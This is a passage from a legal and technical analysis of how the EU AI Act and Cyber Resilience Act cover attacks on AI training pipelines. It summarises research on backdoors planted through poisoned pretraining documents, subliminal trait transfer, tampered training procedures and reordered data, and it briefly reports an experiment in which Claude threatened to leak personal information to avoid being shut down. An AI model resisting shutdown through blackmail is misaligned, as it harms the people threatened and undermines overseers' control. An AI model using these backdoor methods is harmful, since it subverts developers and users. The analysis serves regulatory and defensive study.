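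Manger's attack used a *side channel*, which leaks information in a way the definition doesn't cover. Timing is another. Paul Kocher showed in 1996 that the time a device takes to compute can reveal its secret key. Power consumption can also leak keys. These attacks didn't refute the proofs, because the game includes the referee's answers but not how long the referee takes to give them.

Cryptographers can repair a definition by adding the channel it left out. Once the definition lets the attacker see the referee's response times, it covers every attack based on those times, including ones nobody has devised, whereas adding Kocher's technique to a list of named attacks would cover only that technique.

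### The hidden list

A property requirement also contains a list, made up of the attackers, assets and channels its drafters had in mind, but readers can easily miss it. Comparing the cryptographic definition with the general sentence of Article 15(5) makes both lists visible.

| | Chosen-ciphertext security | Article 15(5), general sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Any program within a computing limit | "Unauthorised third parties" |
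| Assets | The content of encrypted messages | The system's use, outputs and performance |
| Channels | Ciphertexts and the answers to queries | "System vulnerabilities" |
| Bound | A negligible margin over guessing | "Resilient" |

The list of attack channels implicit in a property requirement is usually shorter than a list of techniques. Researchers have described thousands of attacks on models, but a training pipeline has far fewer places where an attacker can get in, and new ones appear mainly when developers change how they build models. This is a good reason to expect property requirements to go out of date more slowly. But omitting a channel can do more damage than omitting a technique, because it exempts every technique that uses that channel.

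### What the general sentence of Article 15(5) leaves out

The Act defines attackers by their legal status, as unauthorised third parties, and sets no limit on their access or spending. This makes the class very broad in one respect, since it includes both students and foreign intelligence services. Only the qualification that solutions be "appropriate" keeps the Act from requiring a small firm to withstand an intelligence service.

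In another respect the class is narrow, because the general sentence covers only attacks by third parties. Suppose an engineer at the firm studied at Harlow Vale and adds the poisoned pages to the training data. The sorter ends up with the same backdoor and other applicants suffer just as much, but the engineer is not a third party. A lawyer would have to rely on other provisions, which may still impose a duty on the provider. Article 15(1) requires an "appropriate level" of cybersecurity without specifying who the attacker is, and the list of named attacks later in Article 15(5) doesn't specify who does the poisoning either.

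Contractors and data vendors are harder to classify. A vendor is a third party with authority to supply data, but presumably not to poison it. The sentence covers a malicious vendor if "unauthorised" describes the act, but may not if it describes the person. The same ambiguity applies to an applicant who submits a CV through the proper form but hides instructions to the sorter in it. Reading the word as describing the act seems more sensible, because otherwise an attacker could escape the rule by opening a customer account.

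AI agents make insiders and outsiders even harder to tell apart. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) warns that attackers could hijack the agents that AI companies use internally, which would then operate as trusted insiders. The general sentence probably covers this, because the person who hijacks the agent is still an outsider. It doesn't cover an agent that misbehaves without anyone directing it to. In an Anthropic experiment the paper describes, the company's model Claude learned from simulated office emails that managers planned to shut it down, and threatened to disclose personal information unless they cancelled the plan, even though no third party had altered anything.

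The sentence also leaves out accidents, which Article 15(4) covers as a matter of robustness. The AI Act requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults but only "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues point out that an earlier EU law, the Cybersecurity Act, doesn't separate accidents from attacks in this way, since its definition of a cyber threat includes unintentional events. They suggest that the AI Act's stricter wording for accidents may reflect the provider's greater control over its own mistakes.

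Under this split, the standard for a defect depends on whether anybody intended it. Suppose the firm's collection software copies one enthusiastic alumni newsletter ten thousand times by mistake, and the sorter learns to favour Harlow Vale graduates. The result might be indistinguishable from the planted backdoor, yet it would face a stricter standard. An inspector could not tell which standard to use by examining the sorter, because intent is a fact about the system's history.

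### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act is the best European example of a whole statute that mainly states properties. It regulates the security of "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software. Part I of Annex I contains requirements "relating to the properties" of products, and Part II contains duties for handling vulnerabilities, so the Act's headings separate properties from processes. The official text is on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

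Part I begins by requiring an appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks. Thirteen more specific requirements follow. Among other things, products must:

- prevent unauthorised access
- keep data confidential
- protect data, commands, programs and configuration against changes that the user has not authorised
- keep essential functions available, even after an incident
- limit attack surfaces, the points where an attacker could get in.

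Some of the thirteen requirements describe features, such as security updates and a way for users to delete their data. The only kind of attack named is denial of service, in which an attacker overwhelms a system so that others cannot use it.

Products must also reach the market without "known exploitable vulnerabilities". This requirement covers new vulnerabilities once they are discovered, so it doesn't need to be amended as research advances. How it applies to AI is less clear. If a published poisoning method works on a certain type of model, a strict authority might say that every model of that type has a known vulnerability, which would make those models hard to sell.

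Part II requires manufacturers to do eight things, including listing the product's software components, testing its security regularly, fixing vulnerabilities without delay and publishing information about those they have fixed.

#### How the properties apply to a poisoned model

Part I fits ordinary software better than it fits a training pipeline. For example, its requirement to protect data against unauthorised changes does not cover the Harlow Vale attack. The attacker wrote the Harlow Vale pages and the firm collected them as published, so nobody altered the firm's data. The sorter that the firm sells can store and process data faithfully and still contain the backdoor. The requirement still depends on a hidden list of assets, and that list omits what a model learns from data, which is what the attack damaged.

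Other provisions partly fill the gap. Article 13 requires a manufacturer to assess cybersecurity risks and to take the results into account from planning through to maintenance, including while it trains its model. For high-risk AI systems, Recital 51 says the assessment should consider attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter the system, including through "data poisoning or adversarial attacks". So even this property-based law names specific attacks on AI, though only in a recital. AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 77*, which belongs to the AI Act, contains nearly the same words as Recital 51.

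Article 13 also requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence when they build in components from others, including free and open-source ones. If the firm shipped some code from a volunteer-maintained conversion program inside the sorter, it would have to check that this code did not compromise the product. The duty falls on the firm, not the volunteers, and applies whatever technique an attacker might have used on the component.

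The risk assessment also determines which of the thirteen properties apply. A manufacturer may decide that one does not apply if it justifies this in its technical documentation. According to recital 55, it should then address any remaining risk in other ways, such as by restricting the product to trusted environments or warning users. Much of the protection therefore depends on this process, and a poor assessment may leave a manufacturer with too few properties to maintain.

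#### Article 12

Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act sets three conditions for a high-risk AI system to meet the AI Act's cybersecurity duty through that law. The product must meet Part I, the manufacturer's processes must meet Part II, and the EU declaration of conformity must demonstrate "the level of cybersecurity protection required under Article 15" of the AI Act. This arrangement doesn't cover accuracy or robustness, so the firm would still have to deal with the duplicated newsletter under the AI Act.

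The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) concludes that the Cyber Resilience Act gives technical content to the AI Act's open-ended term "cybersecurity". This is true of topics such as access control and updates, but less convincing for attacks on training, which Annex I of the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't mention. The annex also opens by requiring an "appropriate level of cybersecurity", which repeats the open-ended term it is meant to clarify.

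The third condition also makes the route partly circular. To count as meeting Article 15, a provider must demonstrate the protection that Article 15 requires, so it still has to work out what protection that is. A provider that ignored data poisoning because Annex I doesn't name it would be taking a considerable risk. The declaration is also a strange place for the demonstration, because its prescribed contents are mostly formalities, such as the product's name, the manufacturer's address and the standards applied. The real evidence would have to be in the technical documentation.

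The EU legislature has since made this route more visible but has not settled the difficulty. Recital 19 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) states that the AI Act should also contain the rule in Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, and that the relationship between the two laws should not change. The new provision has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert's entry *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement*. Product Compliance Institute's *Draft Commission guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), written in April, said the Commission might later issue guidance on how the two laws interact.

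Most duties under the Cyber Resilience Act begin on 11 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The AI Act's cybersecurity duty begins nine days earlier for systems such as the sorter, so a provider that wanted to use Article 12 from that day would have to meet the Cyber Resilience Act early.

### The vagueness objection

Critics of general wording say that developers cannot follow a property requirement that omits important details. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) make this criticism of the AI Act's robustness requirements. They argue that the Act sets general objectives but no parameters, metrics or acceptable thresholds, so providers have to interpret it for themselves, which invites arbitrary choices and superficial compliance. They use "robustness" to mean stable performance under both accidental changes and deliberate attacks,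 so their criticism also applies to Article 15(5).

They propose asking "robustness of what" and "robustness to what" of any such requirement. These questions correspond closely to the specified behaviour and the class *C* in the formal definition, and the answers vary a great deal even between similar systems. Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of AI that detects disease in medical images. One group subjected a kidney cancer system to six kinds of attack, each at three strengths. The other trained a tuberculosis system on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones, with no attacker involved. Both groups measured how much worse the system became at separating positive from negative cases. A developer told only to make a diagnostic system "robust" could reasonably have chosen either test.

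The kidney-cancer test also shows that a rule stating a general property can still depend on named attacks when someone tests for that property. The researchers had to pick six particular attacks, and their result doesn't show how the system would do against a seventh.

Nolte and colleagues found similar problems in the Act's wording. High-risk systems need an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity, while the most powerful general-purpose models need an "adequate" one. The English might suggest a lower standard for the models, but the German text uses *angemessen* for both, and the French uses *approprié*. The choice of metric can matter as much as the wording, because a model may look robust on one measure of accuracy and fragile on another. A provider that is free to choose can pick the measure that makes its model look robust.

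These problems are serious, but they come from leaving a property unspecified. Chosen-ciphertext security is also a property requirement, and it is precise. It was easier to specify because it covers one task for one kind of program. The AI Act covers exam scoring, credit decisions and surgical robots, and no single threshold would suit them all. If legislators had specified the details themselves, they would probably have got them wrong for most systems.

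The usual reply to the objection is that standards should supply the detail. Tamponi and colleagues propose general standards for principles and vocabulary, and separate standards for each field, such as healthcare, that set out which disturbances a system must withstand at each stage of its life. Developers could add to a shared repository of tests and methods, which would keep the detail up to date between official revisions. This proposal is compatible with the Commission's request to the standards bodies, in which the Commission asks for verifiable specifications and allows them to differ by field and use.

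The proposal amounts to writing out the hidden list, one field at a time. Tamponi and colleagues want each field's list of disturbances to be exhaustive but concede that identifying every risk is unrealistic. The general property in the statute would then be useful to cover whatever the standards miss, provided that authorities are willing to enforce it against a developer who has followed the standard. The presumption of conformity makes such enforcement harder.

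The reply also depends on standards that mostly don't exist yet. When Tamponi and colleagues reviewed the committee's plans, they found that work on robustness was still mostly general and focused almost entirely on neural networks. In recital 2 of the Digital Omnibus, the legislature partly blamed the delay in standards for a compliance burden that was "heavier than expected". Until the standards arrive, each provider has to decide which attackers to defend against and which metrics and thresholds to use, and it may not learn whether it chose well until an inspector tells it.

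## Five attacks on training pipelines, tested against the wording of rules

Researchers have published several ways of interfering with training that the drafters of Article 15(5) probably did not have in mind, and five of them are useful for testing the wording. For each one, a provider would want to know whether it falls under a family of attacks named in the Act, under the draft European standard's definition of data poisoning, and under a property requirement. The property requirement used here is the general sentence of Article 15(5), which, in the text on the European Commission's site, requires high-risk systems to resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance".

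The high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027, so no court has applied this wording to an attack. The experimental results below come from the papers, but the legal classifications are interpretations, and a lawyer could reasonably dispute several of them. The classifications also assume that the affected model ends up in a high-risk system, such as the job-application sorter, because Article 15(5) covers only high-risk systems.

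### Planted documents

Studies of poisoned pretraining data used to measure how much data an attacker could poison as a share of the total, often 0.1%. This made large models look fairly safe, because developers train them on more text and a fixed share then means more planted documents. In a 260-billion-token dataset, 0.1% is 260 million tokens. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether attackers need more poisoned documents as the dataset grows. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

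The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document began with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, so that the model would learn to write gibberish after the trigger. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. They trained every configuration three times, for 72 models in all.

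Souly and colleagues measured the attack's success by comparing the perplexity of the model's writing with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and a rise of 50 means the text is noticeably damaged. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, even though the largest models had read over twenty times more clean text than the smallest. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed.

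When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a finished 8-billion-parameter assistant to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. In another experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German. The researchers did not test whether any of their pretraining backdoors would survive the full post-training that turns a model into an assistant, so the 250-document result applies to raw models.

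This attack is clearly data poisoning under both the Act and the draft standard, because an outsider plants documents in the training data. The general sentence also applies, because the outsider alters the system's outputs.

The result matters more for the numbers in a rule than for its words. Suppose a property requirement covered attackers who control up to 0.001% of the training data. An attacker with 250 documents would be over that limit for the 600-million-parameter model, and so not covered, but well under it for the 13-billion-parameter model. A limit of 1,000 web pages, like the one in the sorter's rule, avoids this because it does not depend on dataset size. Percentage limits can also weaken defences. A developer might respond to a duty to take "measures against data poisoning" by capping each website at 0.01% of a 260-billion-token dataset. That cap would let through 26 million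 tokens from one site, about sixty times as many as the 250 documents contained.

Hu and colleagues studied post-training with the backdoored agent described earlier. Besides the ordinary-looking file path, they tried a rare trigger, a row of ten unusual punctuation marks. The table gives the success rates over 32 attempts, with 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned.

| Trigger | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
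|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary file path | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Rare punctuation | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

The attack succeeded more often on larger models with both triggers. Hu and colleagues expect larger commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, but they could not afford to train one. The poison did not make the agents worse at clean terminal tasks. The 4-billion-parameter agents chose the right first token of the command 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for an unpoisoned agent.

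The backdoor's success depended heavily on how the documents presented it. Some imitated conversations in which an agent saw the trigger and issued the command. Others stated the connection as a fact in ordinary prose, for example in a note about a routine software fix. For the file-path trigger in the largest model, the prose documents achieved the 92.7%, compared with 3.2% for the imitation conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean post-training overwrites a copied pattern of response but leaves a learned "fact" in place. A rule that named "planted agent conversations" would therefore have covered the weak version and missed the strong one, though the broader term "data poisoning" covers both.

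The trigger also affects how the attack is classified. An attacker who uses the rare punctuation must put it somewhere the agent will read it, so the attack also involves an input "designed to" make the model err, which is another of the Act's named families. The file path comes from the user's own machine, so nobody designs the input and only the data-poisoning entry applies. That entry is enough to cover the attack. The draft standard's definition fits, and so does the general sentence, because an outsider has altered what the agent does.

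It is less clear how many documents such an attack needs. At a much lower dose of 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the tokens, the rare trigger still worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run, whereas 250 documents were enough to produce gibberish reliably. A drafter who sets the attacker's budget in documents would probably need different numbers for different behaviours.

### Traits carried by unrelated data

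In both of those studies, a close reader of the poisoned documents could have noticed something odd. Cloud and colleagues reported *subliminal learning* in 2025, in which a model picks up a trait from data with no visible connection to that trait.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers. In the original number experiments, this filter removed 23–38% of the data, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026). The researchers then train a second model, the student, on the remaining numbers, without the cat instruction. The student names cats more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

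Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it fragile. They found that it depends on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on to the model instead of all its weights. The effect was strongest with a medium-sized add-on and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context. When they trained and questioned a student with the same opening instruction, it mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of its answers. When they questioned the same student without that instruction, it did so in 12.9%.

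Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, obtained transfer while training all the weights of a small, 160-million-parameter model. The trait sometimes passed between models with different initial weights, training data or designs, though usually much more weakly. This contradicts the view, defended in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), that teacher and student must start from the same initial weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo counted a student as affected if it favoured the animal more than any comparison student did. Between copies of the same model, 97% of students were affected, with a median rise of 35.3 percentage points in the probability of naming the animal. When the initial weights and the order of the training data both differed, 19% were affected and the median rise was 0.8 points. So subliminal learning does not strictly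 require closely related models, but a developer has more reason to worry about it when the teacher and student are closely related.

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tried to transfer traits more serious than animal preferences between models built on the same base. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained a student on number sequences from that teacher. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names, although its training data contained neither names nor French. In another experiment they steered a teacher to cheat at a chess game it could win only by hacking. A student trained on this teacher's numbers tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model. In both experiments the student learned from the probabilities the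 teacher gave to its most likely next tokens, which carry more information than the numbers alone. Dubiński and colleagues also transferred the French backdoor through plain numbers, but used 4.5 million sequences instead of 90,000.

Suppose the firm with the job-application sorter fine-tunes it on formatting exercises written by a vendor's model. The vendor's model favours graduates of the Harlow Vale Institute, and the sorter picks up the preference, though no exercise mentions the institute. The classification of this case depends on how the vendor's model acquired the preference.

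If an outsider planted it there to reach the vendor's customers, they used the vendor's model to manipulate the firm's training data, which seems to count as "data poisoning" under both the Act and the draft standard. "Model poisoning" may also fit, since the vendor's model is arguably a pre-trained component used in training the sorter. The general sentence of Article 15(5) covers the attempt. Nief and colleagues warn that malicious actors could hide behavioural signals in training data in this way.

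A provider can normally deal with data poisoning by finding and deleting the bad records, but here there may be none. Tang and colleagues recorded how often a biased teacher used each number at the start of a reply, then filled new sequences with random numbers drawn at those frequencies. The new sequences still carried 40–92% of the original effect in one family of small models, and 5–36% in another. At least part of the signal was therefore in the statistics of the whole file rather than in any single sequence.

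The rules apply much less well if nobody planted the preference and the vendor's model picked it up from, say, an enthusiastic alumni forum. The draft standard's definition of data poisoning begins with "the attacker", and the Act's entry refers to "attacks", but this case has no attacker. The general sentence doesn't cover it either, because it requires an attempt by a third party.

The general sentence may still apply indirectly. Once the sorter favours Harlow Vale, a dishonest applicant can add the name to a CV and rise to the top. That applicant would be exploiting a vulnerability to alter the sorter's output, and a property requirement concerns what attackers could do, even if nobody has done it. "Model flaws" might apply for the same reason, because Nolte and colleagues read the term as flaws that enable exploitation. But this argument works only for traits that someone could exploit.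 If the sorter had inherited a tendency to rank applicants with long surnames lower, those applicants would suffer and nobody could easily take advantage of it. Article 15(4), on errors and faults, would have to cover the case, and it is debatable whether there is a fault when every part of the pipeline worked as its designers intended.

### Tampering with how training runs

*Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes another option for attackers who can reach the training software, aimed at a newer type of language model. Most language models write from left to right, one token at a time, but a *masked diffusion* model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several rounds. During training, the software replaces words in real text with blanks, and the model learns to restore them.

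The attack, called ShadowMask, changes this blanking step and some of the data. Ordinary training replaces every removed word with a blank. In ShadowMask's poisoned examples, a removed word becomes the trigger with probability ρ and a blank with probability 1 − ρ, and the model is trained to restore the attacker's text. The model therefore learns to treat the trigger as a special kind of blank and fill it with that text. Training on the other examples is unchanged, so the model behaves normally when the trigger is absent.

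Cao and colleagues compared ShadowMask with an attack that changed only the data. In a model with 139 million parameters, ShadowMask succeeded almost every time when 0.1% of the training examples were poisoned, while the data-only attack often failed even at 1%. The gap depended on the target text the model had to write. With 1% of examples poisoned and a target of 36 tokens, ShadowMask succeeded about 95% of the time and the data-only attack about 53%, but with a single-token target the data-only attack succeeded only 1.56% of the time. In an 8-billion-parameter model that answers questions, ShadowMask succeeded every time, and the share of good answers to ordinary questions fell only from 85.3% to 82.0%.

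This attacker needs much more access than someone who publishes web pages. Cao and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the training process and releases the finished model, and that the victim adopts the model after checking only the quality of its normal output. They acknowledge that this assumes more than pure data poisoning does, but consider it realistic where a firm outsources training or downloads a public model.

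"Data poisoning" describes only the changed examples, which had much less effect without the changed procedure. The draft standard's definition has the same limitation because it refers to manipulating data. "Model poisoning" fits better, but the Act ties it to "pre-trained components used in training". The entry therefore applies if the sorter firm downloads the tampered model and trains it further on job applications. If the firm uses the model as downloaded, it does no training in which the model could be a component, so on a literal reading the entry does not apply. The firm would then have a lighter duty because it had done less work on the model. A court would probably try to avoid this result, perhaps by relying on "model flaws" or on the list being open. The NIST catalogue's broader definition does not create this problem.

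An older attack leaves every training example unchanged. Developers train most neural networks by stochastic gradient descent. The software divides the data into small batches, shows them to the model one at a time and adjusts the weights slightly after each. The method assumes that batches arrive in random order, but Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, observed that developers rarely check this. An approximate formula for one pass through the data shows why the order matters:

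θ_end ≈ θ_start − η Σ_j *g*_j + η² Σ_j Σ_{k<j} *H*_j *g*_k

Here θ stands for the model's weights and η for the size of each adjustment. The gradient *g*_j is the direction in which the error on batch *j* grows fastest, and *H*_j describes how that gradient changes as the weights move. An attacker who reorders the batches leaves the first sum unchanged but changes the double sum, because it pairs each batch with those before it.

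An attacker can make a model less accurate by changing the order of its training data. On a standard set of small photographs, a model trained normally classified 90.5% of test images correctly. When Shumailov and colleagues rearranged whole batches, accuracy fell to between 78% and 80%. When they also moved individual images between batches, no model scored above about 31%. However, rearranging whole batches had almost no effect on a model that classified news articles.

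To plant a backdoor, the attacker chooses genuine examples whose combined effect on the weights resembles that of poisoned ones. A conventional attack with altered images made the trigger work 99% of the time. Using only genuine images, an attacker who could see inside the model achieved 91%, plus or minus 13 points. An attacker who could not see inside it, and trained a substitute model as a guide, achieved 68%, plus or minus 19 points. Some variants use every example exactly once, while others repeat some and leave others out, so the popular description of these attacks as changing only the order is slightly too simple.

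These results are from image and news classifiers that saw the same data many times, and in the basic attack, the attacker only observes the data during the first pass. Developers of language models may go through their pretraining data only once, as Hu and colleagues did, which would leave this attacker little opportunity to act. The study is better evidence of a gap in the vocabulary of rules than of a present danger to large language models.

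The Act's wording does leave a gap, though. It refers to attacks that try to manipulate "the training data set". In mathematics, a set has no order, so rearranging its members doesn't change it. A lawyer could instead argue that manipulating how a dataset reaches the model is a way of manipulating the dataset, and neither reading is absurd.

A note to the draft standard's definition of data poisoning says that people may also call the attack "data manipulation", a term it borrows from an international standard for measuring the size of software. The international standard defines the term as "any processing of the data other than a movement of the data" between storage and a working process. A data-ordering attack can take place during this movement. The note probably was not meant to exclude anything, and CEN-CENELEC could delete it before the draft is final, but a provider could cite it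 to argue that the definition doesn't cover data-ordering attacks.

The general sentence of Article 15(5) covers this attack better. It applies whether the attacker changed the data or its order, as long as an outsider altered the system's outputs or performance by exploiting a vulnerability. The weakness is also AI-specific under the test that Nolte and colleagues propose, because no sequence of training batches could affect a handwritten points system. However, Shumailov and colleagues suggest that the attacker's code could sit in the operating system, the disk, the storage manager or the sampling software. The draft standard leaves the conventional security of such infrastructure to other standards, so a provider could find the damage covered in one standard and the place to prevent it covered in another.

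### The answers side by side

| Attack | Named family in Article 15(5) | Draft standard's definition of data poisoning | General sentence of Article 15(5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 planted documents (Souly and colleagues) | Covered: data poisoning | Fits | Covered |
| Backdoored agent (Hu and colleagues) | Covered: data poisoning | Fits | Covered |
| Subliminal learning that an outsider causes on purpose | Probably covered: data poisoning, perhaps also model poisoning | Probably fits | Covered |
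| Subliminal learning by accident | Not covered, except perhaps as a model flaw | Does not fit: no attacker | Covered only if someone could exploit the trait |
| Altered training procedure (Cao and colleagues) | Model poisoning if the victim trains the model further; otherwise doubtful | Fits only the changed examples | Probably covered if an outsider is responsible |
| Rearranged data (Shumailov and colleagues) | Doubtful | Doubtful | Covered if an outsider is responsible |

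The papers support only part of this table. Souly et al. and Hu et al. call their attacks data poisoning or pretraining poisoning, so the first two rows are well supported. Cao et al. contrast their method with standard data poisoning, which supports the third column of their row. Shumailov et al. describe some of their attacks as poisoning but stress that the dataset stays unchanged, so their wording doesn't settle the answer. The other entries are legal interpretation, and "doubtful" means that both readings seem arguable.

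### Three kinds of novelty

Each of the five studies was new in a different way, and a drafter would have to respond to each differently.

Some research produces *a stronger version of a named attack*. Data poisoning was already a familiar term when Souly and colleagues showed that it needs fewer documents than people thought, and when Hu and colleagues showed that it can survive clean post-training and make an agent run commands. A statute that named "data poisoning" would not need amending after these results, but test writers would have to change a lot, including the assumed number of planted documents, the size of the model and the stage of training they check.

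Other research finds *a new route to a named effect*. ShadowMask and the data-ordering attack both produce backdoors, as poisoned data can, but they interfere with something other than the content of the data. Deliberate subliminal learning is also in this group because the training data has no visible connection with the behaviour it causes. Lists can miss these new routes when they define attacks by what the attacker touches, as the Act does when it refers to the training data set and pre-trained components. An entry for "attacks that give a model hidden behaviour during training" would have covered all three routes, but engineers would have had less guidance on where to look.

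Accidental subliminal learning comes closest to *an effect that no name covers*. No entry clearly describes a model acquiring a trait from unrelated data when nobody intended it to. Adding "subliminal learning" to a list of attacks would not cover this case, because an accident is not an attack. The drafters would need a duty that applies to accidents, or a separate duty to check what a teacher model passes on.

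Which group an attack falls into depends on the text it is tested against. Using a tampered model without further training may be a new route that the Act's list misses, but under the NIST catalogue it is an ordinary case of model poisoning. The five studies suit a test of wording but are not a representative sample of research, so the number in each group can't be used to estimate how often each kind of novelty occurs.

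### Where the property wording fails

The general sentence handled new routes better than the list did because it doesn't mention data, components or procedures. However, the phrase "attempts by unauthorised third parties" limits it to deliberate acts and restricts who can commit them.

#### Intent

The draft standard makes intent more important than the Act does. Its introduction repeats the phrase "unauthorized third parties", but its definition of cybersecurity for AI systems, taken from Recital 76 of the Act, refers to "malicious third parties". A researcher who plants a harmless backdoor on the open web to prove a point, without asking the developer, is unauthorised but not obviously malicious. If the planted pages later reach the sorter's training data, the general sentence applies, but the draft's definition arguably does not.

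A careless vendor is neither unauthorised nor malicious. With subliminal learning, an inspector could not tell, even from the complete file of formatting exercises, whether the vendor had planted the preference or had never noticed it. The inspector would need the vendor's records, and perhaps its emails.

A formal property requirement can also miss accidents, because it begins "for every attacker *A* in a class *C*". A drafter can cover them by including in *C* an attacker who does nothing. The system must then keep to its specified behaviour even when nobody interferes.

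That repair exposes a problem with the specified behaviour. The sorter's rule compared each application's rank with the rank it would have had if the attacker had published nothing. When the attacker does nothing, this compares the sorter with itself, so the sorter always passes. The rule needs a standard that does not refer to an attacker. For example, it could require that two applications identical except for the name of the institute rank within ten places of each other. Both an accidental and a planted preference for Harlow Vale would breach this version.

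#### Who the attacker is

ShadowMask raises a similar problem. The general sentence protects against attempts to "alter" a system's outputs, which suggests that a proper version existed first. With planted documents, one can imagine the same model without them. But if the attacker built and released the whole model, there is no untampered version to imagine. A sensible reader would say that the attacker altered the victim's system by making it behave worse than the victim had reason to expect. That reading again depends on a standard of behaviour that somebody has to write down.

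Whether the sentence covers a tampered model also depends on who supplies it. If a stranger publishes the model and the sorter firm adopts it, the stranger is a third party. If a contractor trains it for the firm, the contractor's status is as uncertain as a malicious data vendor's. If the company that trained the model also sells the finished sorter under its own name, it is the provider, and no third party is involved. A provider that puts a backdoor in its own product may well break other rules, but it does not break this one.

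Data ordering adds possible attackers whom drafters can easily forget. Shumailov and colleagues point out that different parties may control the disks, storage and software used to train a large model. A cloud company that delivers the firm's data has permission to handle it, and its contract probably doesn't specify the order in which batches must arrive.

Drafters could avoid much of this by describing attackers by what they control. In the slide presentation mentioned earlier, Vassilev lists four capabilities an attacker might have: control over the training set, control over the model, control over the source code, and the ability to send queries. This scheme treats an employee, a contractor and a burglar alike if they can reach the same things. The planted documents require control over part of the training set, and ShadowMask requires control over the model and its training code. But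 someone who tampers with a disk so that it delivers genuine data in a harmful order does not clearly have any of the four capabilities. A drafter who borrowed the scheme would have to add control over the delivery of data, and would probably think of this only after reading about the attack.

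## Whether lists of named attacks fall behind

Critics of named-attack requirements argue that a list is out of date by the time anyone has to follow it. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Attackers and researchers find new attacks faster than authorities revise rules.
2. A new attack often falls outside the existing list.
3. Developers defend only against what is on the list.
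4. So lists leave gaps in developers' defences that property requirements would not.

Each of the three premises is partly true, but all are about lists. The conclusion also makes a claim about property requirements, which needs its own support.

### How the European list grew

The AI Act provides a dated record for checking whether new attacks appear faster than rules are revised. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, 2023), a report for the EU's cybersecurity agency, reproduces the proposal's security provision, which was shorter than the one that became law.

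| Date | Text | What it names | What developers must do about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission's proposal | Data poisoning, adversarial examples, model flaws | Prevent and control |
| July 2024 | AI Act as published | The same, plus model poisoning and confidentiality attacks | Prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control |
| May 2026 | Draft standard prEN 18282 | The same five, plus a clause on threats related to generative AI | The same five tasks for the five original headings |

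The list took 39 months to grow from three entries to five, and a committee added generative AI in a draft 22 months after that.

Neither of the attacks added in 2024 was new, although their addition makes the list look as if it had fallen behind. In 2017 Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg showed that a backdoor in a classifier of American road signs could survive retraining on Swedish ones, which is model poisoning in the Act's sense. That year Shokri and colleagues also published a method of membership inference, which is a confidentiality attack. The Commission's drafters could have read about both attacks four years before they published their proposal. The 2021 list was incomplete from the start, and a more thorough survey of the research would have made faster revision unnecessary.

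Prompt injection is a better example of a list falling behind research. Developers began using the term in September 2022, while the EU institutions were still negotiating the Act, but the 2024 text does not mention it. The draft standard of May 2026 defines it, three years and eight months after the term appeared. According to its catalogue entry, CEN-CENELEC expect to publish the standard in January 2027, and the first high-risk duties begin that December. Providers of high-risk systems therefore could not breach the Act by ignoring prompt injection until more than five years after the attack was named.

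The best objection to the claim that attacks outpace revision is that it may hold for individual techniques but not for families of attack. The NIST catalogue's eleven thousand references suggest that researchers publish far faster than any legislature could follow, but most of that work presumably refines or studies families that already have names. New families appear much less often, and the European record contains only one fairly clear case since 2021. A law that named techniques would therefore fall behind within months, while one that named families might need revision only every few years.

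The legislature also changed the property part of the provision. The 2021 proposal protected a system's "use or performance", and the 2024 text protects its "use, outputs or performance". The change could matter for the job-application sorter, because a firm might have argued under the 2021 wording that moving a few Harlow Vale graduates to the top left the sorter's overall performance intact. The implicit list in a property requirement can therefore need revision too, though here the legislature added only one word.

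### Late standards

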